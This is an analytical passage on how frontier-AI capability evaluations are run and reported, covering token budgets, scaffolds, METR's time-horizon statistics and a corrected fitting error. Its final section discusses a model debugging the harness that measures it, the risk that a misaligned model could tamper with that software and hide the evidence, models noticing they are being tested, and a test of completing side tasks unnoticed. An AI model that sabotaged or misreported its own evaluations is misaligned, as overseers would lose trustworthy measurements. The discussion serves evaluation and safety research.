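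Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, on FrontierMath, on the Terminal-Bench command-line tasks and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A developer that keeps the same budget across model generations may therefore underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than the last, even though its procedure looks consistent.

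The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Token use also increased with the time a human expert would need, following a power law across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. This relationship gives developers a better basis for choosing a budget than a single cap for every task, because a limit that is generous for a one-hour exercise could be far too small for a week-long intrusion.

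### Number of attempts

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 would look weak in a single run, but it has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts if they are independent. *When Agents Fail* reports this effect for MiniMax M3 with the OpenCode scaffold, which tried each of 45 coding tasks four times. It averaged 62.8% across those runs, but its score from the same runs was 82.2% when a task counted as solved if any of the four tries succeeded.

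Anthropic applied both kinds of rule to Opus 4.6. For hacking, it counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. For 45 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, it averaged the results of ten attempts, and the model solved 21.24 problems on average against a threshold of 22.5. Counting a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded could not have lowered the score, and a gain of two problems would have put it over the threshold. Crossing the threshold would have required nothing further of Anthropic, which had already met the requirements attached to it.

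Whether a test should credit the best of several answers depends partly on whether a real attacker could tell which one worked. McFadyen and colleagues allowed models up to 999 submissions per attempt, and either told them whether each answer was correct or only acknowledged receiving it. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, and feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. A hacker usually learns at once whether an exploit has worked, so this feedback is realistic in a cyber test. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out, so crediting the best of 30 protocols could greatly overstate how useful the model would be.

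OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost of a success. A 5% success rate may sound more reassuring than it is, because if each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $1,000, which many attackers could afford.

### Refusal training

A refusal counts as a failure unless someone removes it from the results. If a model refuses 20% of the questions in a bioweapons test and would have answered half of those correctly, its score is 10 points too low. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore test model versions that rarely refuse. In its hacking tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also monitored refusals and saw no loss of performance from them.

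Published measurements of how much refusals lower scores are harder to find than those for scaffolds and budgets. A clean comparison would need two copies of the same model that differed only in refusal training. Ordinary snapshots of a model also differ in other ways, so Anthropic's practice of keeping the highest score among them doesn't show how much refusals lowered the others. A test of safeguards, by contrast, has to include the refusals and filters that users will face.

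### Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

Several research groups ran experiments in 2026 that paired every model with every scaffold, to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. They use "harness" to mean roughly the scaffold. The last column of the table counts only variation between average scores. It combines the scaffold's own effect with the interaction, which is how much better a scaffold suits some models than others.

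| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Share due to scaffold and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 from SWE-bench Verified, 2 runs each | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 107 medical tasks, 3 runs each | about 25% |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 from SWE-Bench Pro V2, 1 run each | 20% |

Wang and colleagues reported their figure directly, and it also allows for variation between repeated runs. The other two are calculated from published results. The 20% is based on Dan, Da and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, attributes 31.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the scaffold and 0.36% to the interaction between model and scaffold. The remaining 65% was variation between runs. The shares for the model and the scaffold are both small because most of the variation comes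 from individual tasks and runs. Of the 3.3% due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction, the scaffold and the interaction contribute about a fifth, which is the 20%.

The difference between 20% and 97% is due in large part to which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a public leaderboard. Their scaffolds ranged from a minimal one, with no compaction or retries, to one that checked each step and could return to an earlier state. With models this similar and scaffolds this different, the scaffold was bound to account for a large share of the variation in scores. They kept the tasks, computing environment and 50-step limit the same. Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

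Each of the three models came first with a different one of the three scaffolds. Some of this reordering may be due to chance, since one lead was only half a point.

Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds that are working products, on a benchmark where two of their models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored between 95% and 98% with every scaffold. Those scores left little room for differences. Inkling, a weaker model, varied from 84.1% to 91.6%, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 with one scaffold and 32 with another. The scaffold can also affect token use when it barely affects the score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, so under a tight token limit its measured ability could depend on the scaffold.

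*When Agents Fail* is a broader study, with four main models, four scaffolds, six benchmarks and 52,168 recorded attempts. On LOCA-Bench, which tests long-term planning, MiniMax M3 scored 12.7 with Pi CLI and 87.0 with Codex CLI. But on the 45 coding tasks, the same model scored lowest with Codex CLI (30.6) and highest with OpenCode (62.8). Wang and colleagues found that no scaffold was best across models and tasks. A scaffold's good results on a coding test are therefore weak evidence that it elicited the model's full ability on a biology or cyber test.

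A setting that explains little of the variance overall can still have a large effect in one case. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured safe behavior rather than capability, the scaffold explained about 0.5% of the variance in 60,112 results but moved one model's score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points. A rule-out concerns one model and one hazard, so the useful number is how much better settings raise that model's score on the test for that hazard.

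### Standard or strongest settings

Evaluators disagree about whether to use the same settings for every model or adjust them to get the best performance from each. Those who favor the same settings want differences in scores to reflect differences between models. METR uses a shared task suite and a small set of scaffolds for its time-horizon estimates. When it moved to new evaluation software and expanded the suite, it retested models to keep the results comparable.

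Anthropic's trial of how much Opus 4.6 helps virologists did not give participants equal time with each model. They had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. The average score was 0.52 with Opus 4.6 and 0.61 with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic acknowledged that the extra day might explain some of the difference. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the newer model was less helpful.

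Removing limits can also make a measure unusable. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that without a token cap, success rates would become too high to estimate time horizons reliably. Keeping the cap avoids this problem, but the estimate then describes a restricted model.

A rule-out is a claim that nobody could plausibly get the dangerous result, and an attacker has no reason to use the standard scaffold. OpenAI says such a claim needs the strongest credible set-up, including the tools, scaffold and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ. If avoidable limits prevent the model from succeeding, OpenAI regards the low score as a failure of measurement. It also concedes that building the best possible scaffold for every model and task is impractical. The rule therefore depends heavily on what counts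 as "credible", and the developer should justify its choice of set-up by describing the attacker it has in mind.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues would accept either a fixed scaffold or a grid of models and scaffolds, provided that evaluators disclose the details. Disclosure is enough for a reader comparing products, but not for ruling out a capability, because disclosing a test's weakness does not make the test stronger.

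A developer can use both approaches, with a standard run to compare the new model with the last one and a stronger run to support the decision about safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve across a wide range of budgets. This serves both purposes because evaluators can compare models at the same budget and see whether the score has levelled off.

If the score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model completes 10 steps of an attack with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If the log-linear trend continued, which it may not, the model would complete 22 steps with a billion tokens. The developer can claim only that the model fell short of the threshold with up to 100 million tokens, and must then argue that a realistic attacker would not use more. A score that levels off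 can also understate what the model can do, because a time limit or poor context management may have stopped its progress.

### The 2025 criticism and later system cards

In 2025, critics of the companies' evaluation reports said that outsiders could not tell whether the elicitation was adequate, and that the visible evidence often suggested it was not. They pointed to missing tools, models that gave up early and answers that failed because of their format, all problems a determined user could fix.

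Their best example involved RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's results. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Researchers also repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised one set of results from 5% to 100%. The critics accepted that Meta's model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

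Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, addresses part of this criticism. It gives numerical thresholds for many tests and often explains what they represent. For AI research, Anthropic ran 30 trials of each evaluation and in most cases reported the highest score. It also disclosed the result from the experimental scaffold, even though this weakened its case for a rule-out.

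The card is less convincing on whether these measures were enough. Anthropic used Claude to compare results across its AI research tests, which revealed grading failures and problems with the format of submissions. The company thought these problems did not affect its overall conclusion, partly because it had run many trials and reported the maximum. That argument works for occasional failures, but if all 30 trials lack the same tool or use the same poor scaffold, the maximum will still be too low.

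Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and asked them to allow for three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Five initially said that the model could then probably replace an entry-level researcher, or already could. Anthropic contacted all five, who either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It was right to ask about better scaffolding, because users will keep improving scaffolds after a model's release. But following up on worrying answers is a fair check only if the company examines the reassuring ones just as closely.

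### Tool, configuration or test plan

Elicitation settings span more than one part of the assurance problem, as compaction shows. The code that summarises old material is part of the tool, and engineers can test whether it preserves a password or a file path. The point at which compaction starts, such as 130,000 tokens, is part of the tool's configuration. The decision about whether a cyber rule-out needs compaction belongs in the test plan, because it depends on what a real attacker would do.

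The same division applies to the other settings. Scaffold code and tool interfaces are software that can contain bugs. Token limits, numbers of attempts and the exact model version are configuration, which the harness should record with every result. Someone also has to justify those values for the claim the developer wants to make, which in DO-330's terms is closer to validation than to verification. A harness that stops every attempt at 2 million tokens passes verification if its requirements specify that limit, but the limit may still be useless for ruling out a capability.

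The checks needed therefore depend on what changed. If engineers change the scaffold's code, they should repeat its tests and then compare a familiar model's scores on the old and new versions. A change to a budget or tool list needs the same comparison, even if the code is unchanged. If the developer changes its view of what attackers can afford, earlier rule-outs may no longer hold, even if the software is fine.

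A new model should also count as a change. The experiments on budgets and scaffolds suggest that settings that drew out one model's full ability may hold back the next. DO-330 ties the evidence for a tool to the tool and its operational environment, so an evaluation team could easily overlook the need to recheck an unchanged harness. Before relying on a low score, the team should at least try the new model on a sample of tasks with several scaffolds and a much larger budget. If any of these raises the score substantially, the old settings are no longer suitable for a rule-out.

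## From individual runs to a reported number

After the scorer has marked every attempt, the harness turns a thousand or more passes and failures into one figure. A mistake in the code that does this changes the reported result even if every run went perfectly. The best-documented example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR has published its analysis code, its data and an account of a mistake it made.

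### The time-horizon model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. It needs a length for every task, so METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If a task has no usable human time, someone with relevant expertise estimates its length. METR runs each new model six times on each task and restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating and settle any score changes before the results go into the analysis code.

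The code treats every run as a pass or a fail, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. It then fits a logistic curve for each model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human and *p* is the predicted probability that the model completes it. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^β, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^β. That factor is about 1.5 if β is 0.6 and about 1.7 if β is 0.8.

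The same two numbers give the horizon for any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the length at which (*h*/*t*)^β equals 4:

80% horizon = *h*(1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this gives about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6 and about 2.1 hours if β is 0.8. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ by almost a factor of two in the length of task they complete reliably.

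Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explained in a note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at very hard tasks. Success on those tasks makes the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

### The regularization mistake

The code was supposed to find the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), written by Alexander Barry, explains that until 3 March 2026 it did something else. It looked for the values that maximised

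*C* × (weighted log-likelihood) − (sum of β²)

with *C* set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to stop a model from fitting random noise. In this case it made the code accept a slightly worse fit in exchange for a smaller β, so every curve came out a little too shallow.

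A shallower curve can move the 50% horizon in either direction. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon and the suite contains none longer than 30 hours, so the fit depends mainly on tasks where the model usually succeeds. If the curve flattens, it tilts around a point in that range and reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are too long, so the curve tilts around a point where the model usually fails and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

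In the table's invented example, the strong model completes two thirds of five-hour tasks on both of its curves, and the weak model completes one third of ten-minute tasks on both of its curves.

| | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, best fit | 0.8 | 11.9 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Strong model, too shallow | 0.7 | 13.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Weak model, best fit | 0.8 | 4.2 minutes | 45 seconds |
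| Weak model, too shallow | 0.7 | 3.7 minutes | 31 seconds |

The real errors followed this pattern. According to METR, removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less. The penalty had generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models, especially those of earlier models.

One line of code therefore overstated the model's 50% horizon and understated its 80% horizon. A developer that relied on the 50% horizon to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy would have been too cautious. If it had relied on the 80% horizon instead, perhaps because its threshold concerned reliable work, it could have mistaken a dangerous model for a safe one.

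METR corrected the code by raising *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in place but makes it too small to matter. METR recorded the correction in its update log on 3 March and listed it in its *Progress Report* (2026) as a "modelling error correction". Neither these documents nor Barry's note explains who found the mistake or how.

The penalty had probably been in the code for about a year, since the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), lists a regularization parameter among its settings. Outsiders could have looked for it, because an early version of the paper linked to the public analysis code.

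Kwa and colleagues had tested the effect of regularization by varying the parameter between 0.01 and 0.2, and concluded that the growth trend was not sensitive to it. If the parameter was the reciprocal of *C*, as it is in much statistical software, the value in use was 0.1. The test would then have compared stronger and weaker penalties without removing the penalty. It also examined the trend across all models, which is not very sensitive to a 20% error in a few models' horizons. Their conclusion about the trend may well have been right, but the test did not establish that any one model's horizon was correct.

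A better test would have been to simulate a model with known *h* and β, generate passes and failures from it, and check whether the code recovered them. With enough simulated models of different strengths, the bias would have appeared as a consistent difference between true and estimated horizons.

### Choices that are not mistakes

It is not always obvious whether an unusual setting in analysis code is a fault. Regularization that penalizes extreme slopes could be sensible with so few long tasks. Barry objected that there was no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, and that it would make more sense to pull them towards the average slope of all the models. When he tried this, the predictions improved as the pull became stronger, up to the limiting case in which every model has the same slope.

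He tested the predictions by cross-validation. For each model, he left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the model's results on the missing family. The version with a single slope did best on both of his measures of error. A separate analysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, has since supported this result. It found that a shared slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

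Barry also tried other curve shapes, including some that assume a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. This assumption matters because a logistic curve with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.8 predicts that a model will fail only about one in 200 one-minute tasks. Real models fail trivial tasks more often. The code can fit those failures only by lowering β, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and lengthens the 50% horizon.

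METR measured the effect by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The other models showed no comparable drop. A container crash during a trivial task can therefore raise the headline 50% horizon of a model as close to the limit of the task suite as Opus 4.6.

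The choice of tasks had a larger effect than the choice of curve. Solutions and instructions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training, and an evaluator could reasonably exclude those tasks. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop comes from the public tasks in RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one of them, its success rate was 100%, up from zero for its predecessor.

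Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore kept the public tasks and treated the 40% drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the result. That judgement is reasonable, but leaving the tasks out would have been reasonable too.

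### Noise in the task lengths

The task lengths are themselves uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. In January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

This noise distorts the result much as the penalty did. Some tasks listed at 12 hours really take 5, so a model that completes them appears to have completed very long tasks. On average, mistaking short tasks for long ones and vice versa makes the curve too shallow. METR expects this to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lower the 80% horizons of models in general.

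Barry estimated the size of the effect with SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). He added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%. This estimate is very uncertain because nobody can observe results in the noise-free range. In his simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

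| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The figure for a single slope is calculated from METR's published adjustment. None of the rows involves a new run of the model. If a developer had set a threshold at 10 hours, whether Opus 4.6 crossed it would depend on the choice of analysis. A developer can guard against this by choosing the analysis before seeing the results and, as with the rules for counting cheating, by reporting the alternatives.

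### What the confidence interval covers

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon, calculated by bootstrapping. The code samples task families at random, with repeats allowed, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve to this new dataset, records the horizon and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded horizons. Reproducing all of METR's results takes roughly 300,000 logistic fits, according to Kwa, which is one reason METR has kept the model simple.

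The intervals are wide, often a factor of 2 in each direction, which for a 12-hour estimate would be roughly 6 to 24 hours. The correction of up to 20% is small by comparison, as is each alternative in the table on its own. But combining the exclusion of public tasks with the adjustment for noise would give a result just below 6 hours, so several defensible choices can together move an estimate outside a typical interval. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At the time, METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

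The mistake still matters even though it fitted inside the interval. The interval reflects the uncertainty from using a limited set of tasks and attempts. Each resampled dataset went through the same code, with the same penalty, so the whole interval shifted with the estimate. More tasks would have narrowed the interval without removing the bias.

Comparisons between models are also more precise than the individual horizons, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate, and some of that shared error cancels out. A mistake that moves the estimates for strong and weak models in opposite directions does not cancel out. Before the correction, the estimates overstated the gap between GPT-4 and the newest models.

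These problems are getting worse as models improve. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. A model near that limit completes most of the tasks, so its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, the evaluation framework it had developed in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. At the same time, it expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring contained an error or a model could easily cheat.

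METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and some changed substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates for older models tended to fall and those for newer models to rise, so progress since 2023 appeared faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. All of these figures predate the March correction.

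With two changes at once, nobody could tell from the new estimates alone which change was responsible. METR therefore ran some models on both sets of tasks in both frameworks. The three models with all four results had these 50% horizons, in minutes:

| Tasks and framework | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
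| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

Moving to Inspect hardly changed the measured time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For o3, it lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Either the framework's effect depended on the tasks, or random variation between runs accounted for much of the difference. METR attributes most of the changes in its published horizons to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small share to the framework.

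The horizons measured in Inspect on the old tasks all fell within the earlier confidence intervals, but this is weak evidence that the frameworks are equivalent. The intervals allow for a completely different sample of tasks, and both measurements used the same tasks. METR also compared each model's success rates task by task, which is a more sensitive method, and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR suspects that the scaffold and prompts in Vivaria suited those two models slightly better. If so, the difference came from elicitation rather than a fault in either framework.

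The causes can be separated only for models that METR tested in enough combinations of tasks and framework. METR made one of the older GPT-4 estimates on the new tasks while still using Vivaria, so the change of framework cannot have contributed to the 35% fall in that model's horizon. For GPT-5, METR's comparison of the two frameworks gives no figures, so it is impossible to tell how much of its 55% rise came from each cause.

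METR accepted that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new horizon is therefore a slightly different quantity. It had good reason to change suites, since the new one has more than twice as many long tasks. But a threshold set in hours under the old suite may not mean the same thing under the new one.

### When implementations disagree

In 2023, Hugging Face investigated why Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and it had three implementations in common use. The model scored about 64% with both the original code and Stanford's HELM framework, but about 49% with the EleutherAI software that the leaderboard used.

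All three programs used the same questions but determined the model's answer differently. The original code compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the single most probable next token, so the model could lose a mark by starting its reply with something other than a letter. The EleutherAI version compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. The prompts also differed slightly. Each program worked as its developers had intended, but readers could not tell from a report of "MMLU: 49%" alone what had been measured.

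The same thing happens with agents, whose set-ups can differ in many more ways. For example, Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and RE-Bench did not match those published elsewhere, which gave people a reason to investigate.

A recent dispute concerns METR's 80% horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis posted on a forum, applied a different statistical model to METR's published results, one that allowed tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty. It found that the horizon doubled about every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate, but its 80% horizons were very different from METR's. For a model that a METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, and about 5 minutes for a task drawn at random from those of the same length.

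The second definition is more useful in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether a task will be unusually hard for a model. But that doesn't make the 5-minute figure correct. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model with the same definition, and his 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. He suggested that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The author replied that this could plausibly explain the gap.

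The growth rate therefore held up under a completely different statistical method, but the 80% horizon did not. A developer could cite METR's data as evidence that horizons have been doubling every few months, but would have much weaker support for arguing from the 80% horizon that a model cannot work reliably for more than an hour.

### Reproduction as evidence

How much a successful reproduction shows depends on which parts of the original the second team replaced.

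| What the second team does | Faults it could reveal | Faults it would share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the published analysis code on the published data | A number copied wrongly, or an undisclosed step | Mistakes in the code, the runs and the tasks |
| Repeats the runs in the same harness | A lucky or unlucky result | Mistakes in the harness and the tasks |
| Runs the same tasks in another framework | Faults in one framework or scaffold | Broken tasks, wrong scoring rules and shared analysis code |
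| Writes its own analysis of the same data | Mistakes in the analysis code | Mistakes in the runs and the tasks |
| Measures the same ability with new tasks | Peculiarities of the original tasks | Assumptions common to both designs |

Anyone who ran METR's code in 2025 and got the published horizons would have confirmed only that METR had reported its output honestly, because the mistaken penalty would have been in both calculations. METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect was a much more demanding test, since it replaced the software that ran every attempt. But the results from both frameworks went through the same curve-fitting code, so the comparison didn't reveal the mistake either. METR corrected it about five weeks after publishing the results.

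Someone who wrote a new program from the description of the model could have noticed the difference, because a logistic regression without a penalty would have given lower 50% horizons for the strongest models. This would have taken far fewer resources than repeating the runs. It might still have missed the problem, since some widely used statistical packages apply a similar penalty by default, and two teams that accept the same default can get identical wrong results.

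Testing on new tasks is the broadest check but the least precise. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They attributed part of the gap to underestimated task lengths. Annotators had labelled four sampled tasks as fixes that take less than 15 minutes, but METR's contractors needed between 8 and 84 minutes for them. Underestimating how long easy tasks take shortens the measured horizons of weaker models, which makes progress look faster. The SWE-bench Verified result therefore supports the claim of rapid growth but cannot confirm any particular horizon.

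To check a rule-out, outsiders need the result of every attempt, the length or difficulty assigned to each task, and the weights used to combine the results. With these they can write their own analysis without access to the model or to any dangerous task material. If a developer publishes only a final score, outsiders can't check the calculation without repeating the evaluation.

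## Who builds and checks the harness

Publishing the result of every attempt lets outsiders check the calculation, but most of the software that produced those results is still the developer's own. Anthropic ran every evaluation in the Opus 4.6 system card in-house unless the card names an outside tester. Anthropic therefore built the model, ran most of the tests and made the case for release.

This can cause problems even when everyone is honest. People who work together share beliefs about how a model behaves, what an attacker would do and which parts of the software they can trust, so they tend to leave the same things unchecked. Separate companies can also leave the same things unchecked, as happened when Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access.

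Suppose a developer has two checks on its harness, and each misses 10% of faults. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults escape both checks. Now suppose both checks share an assumption that prevents them from finding the same 5% of faults. If each check still misses 10% of faults overall and their other misses are unrelated, about 5.3% of faults escape both, more than five times as many. The developer could not discover this by measuring each check's miss rate separately.

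Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team gives some protection because it criticises a capability report that other teams wrote. It can challenge an argument or ask for another test. But a critic who works from the same scores will not learn that a scorer rejected valid answers unless someone checks the model's attempts.

### Opus 4.6 and its own evaluation code

Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.6 that it had relied heavily on the model, through Claude Code, to find and fix faults in the software that was evaluating the model and to interpret the results, all "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software that measures its capabilities. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

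Anthropic thought the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it believed its current training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but its statement does not identify the code the model changed or who reviewed the changes.

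The second reason is partly circular, because Anthropic looked for misaligned goals by evaluating Opus 4.6, and a model that could tamper with evaluation software might also hide the evidence. It is not entirely circular, because Anthropic also considered how the model behaved in ordinary internal use, examined its internal workings and brought in outside testers. The first reason depends less on tests of Opus 4.6, but it assumes that the model resembles its predecessors.

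One of the outside testers was Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models. According to a passage of the system card quoted by Ivanov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, Apollo received two early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

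METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's reasoning in more detail. METR agreed that the training process was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that Anthropic had found no evidence of them. It was "uncertain" about the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and some tests relied largely on automatic grading by Claude Opus 4.5, a closely related model.

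METR still agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. It said its confidence was based partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate sabotage, but unintentional mistakes are probably the more common danger. Suppose a model wrongly treats timeouts as normal on hard tasks. While debugging the harness, it leaves in place a time limit that is far too short. It then runs into that limit during the evaluation, and when staff ask it to analyse the results, it attributes the failures to a lack of ability. The same mistake has affected the software, the score and the check on the score.

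There is no public evidence that this happened with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did tell METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's performance. The disclosure slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

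In aviation, a program that writes part of a TQL-4 tool needs the same qualification level as the tool unless someone verifies what the program writes. A developer could hardly qualify a new language model to that standard before testing it, so in practice a person would have to verify every change the model makes to the harness, a check that is easy to skip under time pressure.

### Statements in later system cards

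In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners. In its account of the decision, Anthropic disclosed that it had discovered oversights late in the evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. It was not confident that it had found all such problems. Anthropic did not repeat the statement about debugging in this account.

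Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, also acknowledged errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not believe these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but said they reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. It listed AI-assisted review of code changes among its safeguards. This review could catch a bad change to the harness, but if the reviewer is another version of Claude, it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the code.

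Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and published Mythos Preview's review of the new model's alignment assessment. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the assessment and access to relevant internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that the draft was a fair summary. It added that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure", with some questions about evaluation awareness still open and less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models.

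This was a useful check on whether Anthropic had reported its discussions fairly, but it did not test the evaluation software. The reviewer was also closely related to the model under review. Anthropic says that models which seldom misbehave can help audit others if their failures are independent. That condition is hard to meet within one model family. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic trained it on reasoning transcripts from previous Claude models, which could pass a flaw from one generation to the next.

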